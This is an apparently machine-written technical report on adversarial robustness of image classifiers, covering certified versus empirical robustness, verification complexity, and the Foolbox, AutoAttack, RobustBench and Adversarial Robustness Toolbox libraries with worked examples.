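# Adversarial robustness toolkits and certified robustness for neural networks: what certificates cover and which architectures they reach

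## What an attack shows and what a certificate proves

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs on purpose. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. A change too slight for a person to notice can make such a network misclassify an image. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2019) also lists successful attacks on image captioning and machine translation.

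Attack libraries, such as Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, measure robustness by searching for a harmful change, while certification tools try to prove that no such change exists within a stated limit. CNN-Cert, built by Boopathy and colleagues, is a certification tool for convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. Language models use another design, the transformer, and it is not obvious whether a tool like CNN-Cert can't handle transformers because of its code, its mathematics or something in the idea of a certificate.

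### Scores, margins and threat models

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph gets 7.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "dog" and less for everything else. The model predicts "cat" with a margin of 2.1, which is the difference between the top two scores. An attacker who wants a different prediction has to make another class score higher than "cat".

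An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model give a different, wrong output. The threat model is the stated set of changes an attacker may make, together with what the attacker knows about the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters learned in training. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. This difference matters much more for attacks than for certificates, because a proof that covers every change in the set also covers those a fully informed attacker would choose.

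Most threat models limit the size of the change, measured with an ℓp norm. In a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. Turning a single black pixel white has size 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the slight brightening of the whole picture but not the single white pixel, while an ℓ1 limit of 1 allows the white pixel but not the brightening.

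The ℓp ball of radius ε is the set of all inputs whose distance from the original is at most ε. For a picture with only two pixels, the ball is a diamond in ℓ1, a disc in ℓ2 and a square in ℓ∞, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) illustrate in their survey, *SoK*. They also point out that at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust there. Zhao (2026) concedes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ perfectly models human perception. The argument for using them is that they make the threat model mathematically explicit.

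### One number, bounded from two sides

The minimum distortion of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this number, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack finds an altered picture at ℓ2 distance 3 that gets a different label, the minimum distortion is at most 3. A certificate proves that the prediction stays the same for every change in a stated set. If that set is the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.2, the minimum distortion is at least 1.2, and 1.2 is called the certified radius. Together, these results show that the minimum distortion is between 1.2 and 3.

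In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied their program of that name to a small neural network for aircraft collision avoidance. They tested five arbitrary inputs at five ℓ∞ radii each. For two of the inputs, Reluplex proved that no adversarial input exists within radius 0.025 and found one within 0.05, so the minimum distortion lies between those values. For the other three, no change up to 0.1, the largest radius they tried, altered the network's advice. Proofs took much longer as the radius grew. At one input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds for radius 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

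If an attack finds no adversarial example, or a verifier fails to certify an input, the input may or may not be robust. Fifty attacks may fail and the fifty-first succeed. Boopathy and colleagues recall that many defences looked strong against attacks their designers chose, then failed against attacks adapted to the defence. Li and colleagues explain that when a method fails to certify an input, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to prove that it is.

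In this literature, "certified" means proven and does not imply approval by a regulator or standards body. Katz and colleagues use the word in its official sense when they discuss what certifying avionics for safety-critical use would require. Proofs about the network's outputs would be evidence in that process, but someone would still have to grant the approval.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. It does not establish that the prediction is right. For example, a model that returns the same class with the same confidence for every input would get a certificate for every input, even though it would be nearly useless.

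Scores for a whole test set therefore count correctness too. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and attacks within the allowed radius cause errors on 250 of those, its empirical robust accuracy is 65 per cent. If a certification tool finds proofs for 500 of the 900, its certified accuracy is 50 per cent. The share of images on which the model is both correct and robust lies between those figures, because 150 images withstood the attacks but have no certificate, so whether the model is robust on them is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built to be certifiable, defines this true share as the ε-robust accuracy,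 which equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0. It also warns that research communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a neural network, for instance that the prediction is the same everywhere in some ball. It is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always answered "cannot tell" would be sound but useless. An incomplete verifier fails to prove the robustness of some networks that are robust, which *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls false alarms. Unsoundness is worse, because a wrong "proven" defeats the purpose of having a certificate. Some methods accept a small, stated risk of this error. Li and colleagues class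 them as probabilistic verification, and a typical confidence level is 99.9 per cent.

### The linear classifier, where the two bounds meet

For one simple kind of model the minimum distortion has an exact formula. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The size of the total is the margin. Zhao gives the distance from an input x to the nearest change of class as

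ρ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant and p is the norm that limits the attacker. The denominator uses the dual of that norm. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

A numerical example shows why a different norm appears. Suppose two input values have weights 3 and 4, and the margin is 10. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker can lower both values by ε, which reduces the margin by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. Under an ℓ1 limit, the changes to the two values can total at most ε, so the attacker does best by changing only the value with weight 4, which reduces the margin by 4ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, the most damaging change lowers the two values in the proportion 3 to 4, and the margin falls by 5ε because √(3² + 4²) = 5.

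| Norm limiting the attacker | Worst change of size ε | Fall in the margin | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−ε, −ε) | 7ε | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.6ε, −0.8ε) | 5ε | 10/5 = 2 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −ε) | 4ε | 10/4 = 2.5 |

The numbers 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the weights. The dual norm of the weights is the most margin an attacker can remove per unit of allowed change. Hölder's inequality gives the certificate that no change of size ε removes more than ε‖w‖q, and the attacks in the table remove exactly that much. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to each rival class, and the smallest result is the radius.

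The formula also explains much of what first surprised people about adversarial examples. If a linear classifier for the 784-pixel picture has a weight of 0.1 on every pixel and the margin is still 10, the ℓ2 radius is about 3.6, but the ℓ∞ radius is only 0.13 because the weights add up to 78.4. Zhao concludes more generally that when a model relies on many weak features, an attacker can shift all of them a little in the harmful direction, and the combined effect can exceed the margin.

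### Why deep networks are harder

A deep network has many layers, each of which typically computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. In much of the work on certification, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without a nonlinear function, the network would reduce to a single linear function, and the formula above would suffice.

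A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input and applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. This repetition suits images, because an edge looks much the same anywhere in the picture, and it gives the layer a regular structure that a certification tool can exploit. A transformer mixes information between all positions of a sequence, such as the words of a text, through a step called attention. The mixing proportions depend on the input, so attention multiplies quantities that both change with the input, whereas a convolutional layer multiplies its input by fixed weights.

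Whatever the architecture, certifying an input means solving a minimisation problem. In the notation of Li and colleagues, for an original input x₀ with true class y₀ and a rival class y′,

M(y₀, y′) = minimum of f(x)y₀ − f(x)y′ over all x in the ball around x₀,

where f(x)y is the score of class y. If this minimum is positive for every rival, no change in the ball can alter the prediction. With ReLUs the function is piecewise linear. Fix in advance which ReLUs are active (passing their value on) and which are inactive (returning 0), and what remains is a linear problem that standard algorithms solve efficiently. The trouble is the number of ways to fix them. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such patterns, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

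Katz and colleagues argued that a general shortcut is unlikely. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but no known algorithm reliably finds one in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

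Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses at once, where each clause demands that at least one of three statements hold. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU then evaluates a clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result is 1 if any of the three values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether the output can reach n. A verifier that could always do this quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

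*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. That proof used the input itself as the solution to check, without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive and use linear programming for the rest. They also fixed the step that forces real-valued inputs to behave like true and false. The theorem still holds, and they strengthened it by showing that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Whether a property holds for every input is the complementary question, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists as coNP-complete, though the difficulty is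 the same for anyone running a verifier.

All of this concerns the worst case, and Reluplex was an attempt to do better on networks that people want to use. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output. Reluplex lets these variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after it has repaired the same ReLU five times.

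Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose logic solvers solved at most two each. Harder properties took far longer. One was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four, after about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the worst case of 2³⁰⁰. Reluplex is sound and complete as a mathematical procedure, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the program itself is not guaranteed to be sound because of floating-point rounding.

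Networks for image recognition can have a hundred thousand ReLUs, far more than three hundred, and for these most practical methods give up completeness. They use a relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear operation with simpler bounds that enclose all its possible outputs. They then pass those bounds through the network from one operation to the next, a procedure known as bound propagation. The resulting bounds can be loose. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. But each ReLU can reach 1 separately, so simple interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. This bound is correct but twice as large as necessary, because the method doesn't account for the two ReLUs never being active together. It therefore can't prove that the output stays below 1.5, even though it does. Splitting the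 problem into x ≥ 0 and x < 0 recovers the exact answer but requires solving two problems instead of one.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes this interval method as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. Tighter relaxations exist, but Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius within a constant fraction of the one that complete verification would give. In practice, they add, the tightest linear relaxation that handles each ReLU separately usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.

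## Foolbox: testing a model by attacking it

Foolbox is a Python library of adversarial attacks that began in Matthias Bethge's laboratory in Tübingen. The user supplies a trained model, some test inputs with their correct labels, an attack and one or more values of ε. Foolbox runs the attack and returns the altered inputs, with a record of which ones fooled the model. The user can calculate the model's empirical robust accuracy at each ε from that record.

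Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) built the first version of *Foolbox* around the idea that the most comparable measure of robustness is the size of the smallest change that produces an adversarial example. Foolbox's attacks give an upper bound on that size, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds.

### One code base for three frameworks

Researchers write neural networks in frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, and code written for one doesn't run in another. The original Foolbox avoided this problem by doing its own calculations in NumPy, a library for arrays of numbers, but this made it slow. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues rewrote every attack for version 3, described in *Foolbox Native* (2020). They used EagerPy, a layer that provides a single set of array operations and passes each one to the model's framework. One version of each attack now runs at the framework's own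 speed, on whole batches of images. Among rival libraries at the time, CleverHans worked only with TensorFlow and AdverTorch only with PyTorch. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supported several frameworks but shared the original Foolbox's slower design.

Foolbox's single code base also makes comparisons fairer. If one group builds its model in PyTorch and another in JAX, different implementations of the attack can't explain a difference in their scores.

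Development has since stopped or nearly stopped. The latest release, 3.3.4, dates from 4 March 2024, according to PyUp, which tracks security problems in Python packages. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted no commits in the year to June 2026, though the package still had about 13,800 downloads in a month. Foolbox's developers test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, released in 2021, and expect newer versions to work.

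### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the most damaging change inside a ball of fixed radius. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise the loss and how steeply. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. In the ℓ∞ version it works like this:

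1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image x₀.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the ball: any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value returns to exactly ε away.
4. Clip every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1, then go back to step 2 until the allotted number of steps runs out.

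In symbols, with L for the loss, y for the correct label and Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = clip( Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) ) ).

For example, PGD might attack an image of two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.95, using an ε of 0.10 and a step of 0.08. Suppose the random start is (0.47, 0.98) and the loss rises if the first pixel gets darker and the second brighter. The step leads to (0.39, 1.06). The ℓ∞ ball limits the first pixel to between 0.40 and 0.60 and the second to between 0.85 and 1.05, so the projection gives (0.40, 1.05). Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so clipping gives (0.40, 1.00), and the next step starts there. For an ℓ2 ball, PGD steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a standard length. If the total change from the original image is then longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

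On a linear classifier, a single large step would find the worst change because the gradient is the same everywhere. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the attack needs to recompute the direction as the image changes. Foolbox's documentation lists the one-step version as the fast gradient sign method and a repeated version, which traditionally starts from the original image, as the basic iterative method.

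The standard usage example in Foolbox runs ℓ∞ PGD at eight values of ε between 0 and 1. If the attack fails on an image at ε = 0.01 and succeeds at ε = 0.03, the image's minimum distortion is at most 0.03.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

PGD can use the whole ball, so the adversarial image it finds is often at the edge even when a smaller change would have worked. Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest change that fools the model. DeepFool approximates the network as linear near the current image, uses the distance formula for linear classifiers to jump to the nearest estimated class boundary, and repeats until the label flips. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) takes a gradient step and then resets the length of the change, making it a little shorter if the current image already fools the model and a little longer if it doesn't. A minimum-norm attack needs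 only one run per image, and the distance it finds shows at which values of ε the model fails.

Both kinds use gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, which Foolbox has offered since version 0.11, starts with an image the model already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The image moves along the boundary between the classes until it stops getting closer to the original. HopSkipJump, also in Foolbox, obtains the labels of many slightly altered images at the boundary and uses them to estimate which way to move. Decision-based attacks usually need many more queries than PGD, but they also work where gradients are missing or misleading.

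### Why a failed attack proves nothing

PGD climbs the slope of the loss, and a deep network's loss has many peaks. It may stop at a low peak while a higher one, where the label changes, lies elsewhere in the ball. Ten random starts of 40 steps each test about 400 points, but even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions to search. More steps and starts make a miss less likely but can't rule it out.

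Some defences also make the slope useless, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a model first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD then never leaves its starting point, and the model looks robust at every ε. But moving a pixel from 0.34 to 0.36 changes the rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4, and an attack that needs no gradients can find such changes.

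Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against fully informed attackers, but none had certificates. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models the defenders had chosen. The other two used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly.

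Their main technique runs the real model forwards but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. In the rounding example, the attacker computes gradients as if rounding left every pixel unchanged. Against defences that add randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws. Foolbox can do both. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, version 1.3 added preprocessing steps with custom gradients, and Safety CLI lists a wrapper for averaging over randomness among the additions in 3.3.4. But the user has to recognise that a defence needs one of these and set it up.

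An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. After 2018, many defenders tried to include such attacks in their own tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from major conferences and got around all of them, even though the defenders had attempted adaptive evaluations. I think this is a problem of incentives as much as of skill, because a defender who stops attacking early has a better result to publish.

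### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Adaptive attacks take experts a lot of time, and no two are alike, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that anyone can run without choosing settings. It combines four attacks: two versions of APGD (a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size), a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

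RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers concede in its FAQ that adaptive evaluations are valuable, but argue that a standard attack can estimate robustness accurately if the leaderboard restricts which models may enter. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ask for models whose output is deterministic, whose gradients are not generally zero and which run no optimisation loop while predicting. They think models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust.

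The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. The maintainers list the result of AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, and rank by the lower figure. These are some of the entries as of April 2026, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
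|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, with 300 million synthetic images (rank 1) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained model (rank 2) | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Network with a neural-ODE block (rank 16) | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| k-winners-take-all (rank 94) | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |
| Ordinary training (rank 99) | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The top score was 65.87 per cent in late 2020 and has risen by about eight points since. No entry on RobustBench's April 2026 list dates from after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or people may have stopped submitting models. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model on RobustBench reaches only 42.66 per cent.

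The last two columns show how far a standard attack can fall short. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but APGD with a stand-in gradient, the technique of Athalye and colleagues, lowers its score by two points. The neural-ODE model would rank fifth, but it falls to sixteenth because adversarial images made for the network it was built from also fool it. For k-winners-take-all, an adaptive attack on a different model with the same defence left 0.16 per cent accuracy. Even so, AutoAttack is a much better minimum test than whatever attack a defender happens to pick.

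One small convolutional network on the list also has a certified accuracy of 32.24 per cent, compared with 32.64 per cent under attack. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 points, unlike that of any model near the top. The trade-off is that it classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

Adversarial training has a drawback too, which is lower accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. On the CIFAR-10 ranking above, the robust models' accuracy on these images averaged 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The second figure is the fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness, although about half of the architecture matches across the study are approximate. Bunzel accepts the AutoAttack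 column as reported and so names MeanSparse as the most robust model.

### The same attack in different libraries

Everything so far assumes that the code correctly implements the attack it is named after. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) checked this for 20 attacks in *AttackBench*. They collected 102 implementations from six libraries, including Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), and from the attacks' inventors. They ran these with default settings on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations. They report 815 experiments in total, but the runs they itemise add up to 650.

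To score an attack, they plot the model's accuracy against ε. A strong attack makes the curve drop early, so the area under it is small. For comparison they construct an ideal attack by taking, for every image, the smallest change that any implementation found. If the model's ordinary accuracy is ρ and the ideal attack brings it to zero at ε₀, the score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀ and A* the area for the ideal attack. With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 2, A = 0.9 and A* = 0.6, the score is 0.9/1.2, or 75 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that no other implementation ever found a smaller change. It would not mean that no smaller change exists. The published scores are averages over the models.

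For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9 per cent and ART's version of the same attack scored 26 per cent. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points. ART uses five and the original uses one, so ART's version used up its passes before it could try smaller values of ε. The extra starts might have helped if computing time were unlimited. The original code does not always score higher. For ℓ∞ changes on ImageNet, it scored 39.1 per cent and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97 per cent. The two use different loss functions by default.

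Foolbox's attacks rank among both the best and the worst. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes, its basic iterative method scored 94.6 per cent, third among all attacks. Its version of the Brendel–Bethge attack scored 32 per cent, although Foolbox's own developers created that attack. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the Brendel–Bethge version fooled the models on only 42.9 per cent of images. Without a limit, an attacker can replace the picture with one of something else, so a working attack should always succeed. A lower success rate points to a fault in the attack or its settings, and any user can easily run this check.

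Some faults are bugs. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of the FMN attack crashed in the projection step. According to the Ecosyste.ms release notes, Foolbox's AdamPGD attack did not use the Adam optimisation method until version 3.3.3. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) write that library developers often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. On their project's website, they warn that such errors may have inflated published robustness results.

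The accuracy that remains after running one library's default attack may therefore reflect that attack rather than the model's robustness. No implementation scored 100 per cent, so running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image gives a tighter bound than any single attack. Cinà and colleagues also advise testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

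### Which models Foolbox accepts

Foolbox wraps a PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX model in a small object that records the valid range of its inputs. Gradient attacks need the model to return class scores that the framework can differentiate, while decision-based attacks need only the label. Neither requires particular layers inside the model. For example, RobustBench's maintainers ran the same AutoAttack on convolutional networks and on image transformers, the best of which kept 57.58 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of these attacks make small changes to numbers such as pixel values, so they can't be applied directly to words, which don't vary by small numerical amounts.

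Proofs depend on a model's layers much more than attacks do. To attack a model that multiplies two variables a and b, as attention does, PGD needs the slope of the product at one point, which the framework computes automatically from the values of a and b. A verifier needs bounds on the product that hold for every input in the ball. If a can be anything from −1 to 2 and b anything from −3 to 1, the product can be anything from −6 to 3, but if a and b are linked, the true range may be much narrower. Someone has to derive valid and reasonably tight bounds for each such operation before the verifier can handle it.

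A wrong gradient weakens an attack but can't produce a false adversarial example, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and check the label. A wrong bound, however, can produce a false certificate, which nobody could detect by running the model once.

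## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: attacks, defences and certification modules

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library that offers attacks, defences and certificates. IBM released it as open source in 2018, according to slides from LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation's AI branch. ART moved from IBM to LF AI in July 2020, according to the ART website.

The toolbox's latest release is 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. In June 2026, the page showed about 27,700 monthly downloads, twice Foolbox's figure. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists three critical security flaws in versions up to 1.20.1, all in the component that runs robustness tests on Kubeflow, a system for machine-learning pipelines. One flaw lets a doctored model file run code on the tester's machine.

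### One wrapper for many kinds of model

To attack a model with ART, the user first puts it in a wrapper called an estimator. According to ART's *art.estimators* page, every estimator returns the model's predictions, some also return the gradient of the loss, and those for tree models return a list of the trees. An attack runs on any model whose estimator provides what the attack needs. HopSkipJump needs only predicted labels, so the same code can attack a neural network or a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote). PGD needs gradients, which are useless for a decision tree because its output changes only in jumps. ART has a separate attack for decision trees.

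IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page divides threats into four groups. Evasion, the only kind of attack this report has covered so far, changes a model's behaviour by altering its input. Poisoning tampers with the training data. Extraction steals a model by querying it, and inference uses a model to learn private facts about its training data, such as whether the data included a particular patient. Attackers can also combine these. For example, according to the LF AI slides, someone who has extracted a copy of a model can run stronger white-box evasion attacks on it.

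The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation lists 56 evasion attacks, counting versions for different frameworks separately. Some target speech recognisers, object detectors or malware classifiers. The documentation also lists five groups of defences, including one named "transformer" that is unrelated to the transformer architecture. A defence's inclusion in ART does not mean that it works. ART includes thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, but by 2018 Athalye and colleagues had broken the first two and partially broken the third.

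### Four tools that certify and two that only score

ART's four certification tools all deal with evasion. Three are in the library's "certification" module, but the fourth, for tree models, is in "metrics" alongside scores that provide no guarantee. Users therefore can't tell from a tool's location whether it produces a proof or an estimate.

| Tool | Models it accepts | Meaning of the result |
|---|---|---|
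| Intervals | PyTorch networks whose layers all have an interval rule | Proof that no input in a given box changes the prediction |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | PyTorch networks whose layers all have a zonotope rule | The same, usually with tighter bounds |
| Randomized smoothing | Any PyTorch or TensorFlow 2 classifier | Certified ℓ2 radius for a noise-averaged version of the model, with a small stated risk of error |
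| Clique method | Decision trees and ensembles of them | Certified radius, averaged over the test set |
| CLEVER | Classifiers with gradients | Estimate of a radius |
| Empirical robustness | Classifiers that a supported attack can run on | Average size of the changes one attack found |

### Intervals

Interval propagation keeps track of the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. For an ℓ∞ ball the starting ranges are exact, because each pixel can move by up to ε either way. Write the ranges as a list of centres c and a list of radii r. If a layer computes Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants, its outputs have

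new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The signs drop out of the radius because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction does more harm. Convolutional layers have this form too. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the range. At the end, it certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

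Interval propagation is imprecise because it does not track how values are related. If x lies between −1 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts one range from another and gives [−2, 2]. The same thing happens between layers. Suppose two pixels both range from 0.4 to 0.6, a first layer computes their difference and their sum, and a second layer adds those two results. The output is twice the first pixel, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval propagation gives the difference and the sum a radius of 0.2 each and adds them, so its output range is 0.6 to 1.4, twice the true width. In a deep network this excess can build up at every layer.

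*Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, a tutorial notebook for ART, calls interval certification sound but incomplete. It trains a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then tries to certify the test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01. The share certified is "very low", much lower than zonotopes would achieve. But the method is fast and needs only about twice the computing resources of an ordinary prediction, because each value becomes two, whereas zonotopes can grow hundreds of times larger, especially in memory. The notebook adds that training the network for certification can improve the result by orders of magnitude. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) likewise acknowledges that interval bounds can be quite weak for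 networks in general, but uses them to train networks that do well on certified accuracy.

The notebook's second experiment certifies the same network against "pixel brightening" with a bound of 0.005. Its code lets any pixel brighter than 0.995 rise to 1 and holds all other pixels fixed. MNIST stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so only pixels at step 254 can change, and only by rising one step. A certificate for this threat model would be valid but would cover almost none of the changes an attacker might make.

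ART converts a PyTorch model to its interval version layer by layer and prints a list of the layers it has registered. The notebook's network has only convolutional layers, fully connected layers and ReLUs, plus a step that flattens the grid of values into a single list. ART infers where that step belongs and prints a warning that it has done so. If the inferred position is wrong, the user can build the network by hand from ART's interval layers.

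An operation without an interval rule is a bigger obstacle, because no valid certificate is possible until someone writes the rule. Users should compare the printed list with their model to check that the conversion didn't leave out an operation. If it did, the certificate would apply to a different network.

### Zonotopes and DeepZ

A zonotope keeps the relations that intervals forget. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms,

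x = α₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …,

where each e can be anything from −1 to 1. If x ranges from −1 to 1, then x = e₁, and x − x = e₁ − e₁ = 0, which is exactly right. In the two-pixel example, the pixels are 0.5 + 0.1e₁ and 0.5 + 0.1e₂. Their difference is 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂ and their sum is 1 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂. Adding these gives 1 + 0.2e₁, or 0.8 to 1.2, again with no excess. This works for any combination of weighted sums.

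ReLUs need an approximation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, derived the one that DeepZ uses. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that a ReLU's input x can take. If l is positive, the output equals the input, and if u is zero or less, the output is 0. Otherwise DeepZ encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram and writes the output as

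λx + μ + μe_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The new error term covers the gap between the ReLU and a straight line. Singh and colleagues proved that this slope gives the parallelogram with the smallest area.

The earlier example ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value of x, shows the benefit. With x = e₁, both ReLUs have λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. The first becomes 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂ and the second −0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃. The e₁ terms cancel, leaving 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. This gives the exact range, 0 to 1, whereas intervals gave an upper bound of 2. For single values, however, zonotopes can be looser than intervals. The zonotope for the first ReLU alone ranges from −0.5 to 1, although a ReLU is never negative.

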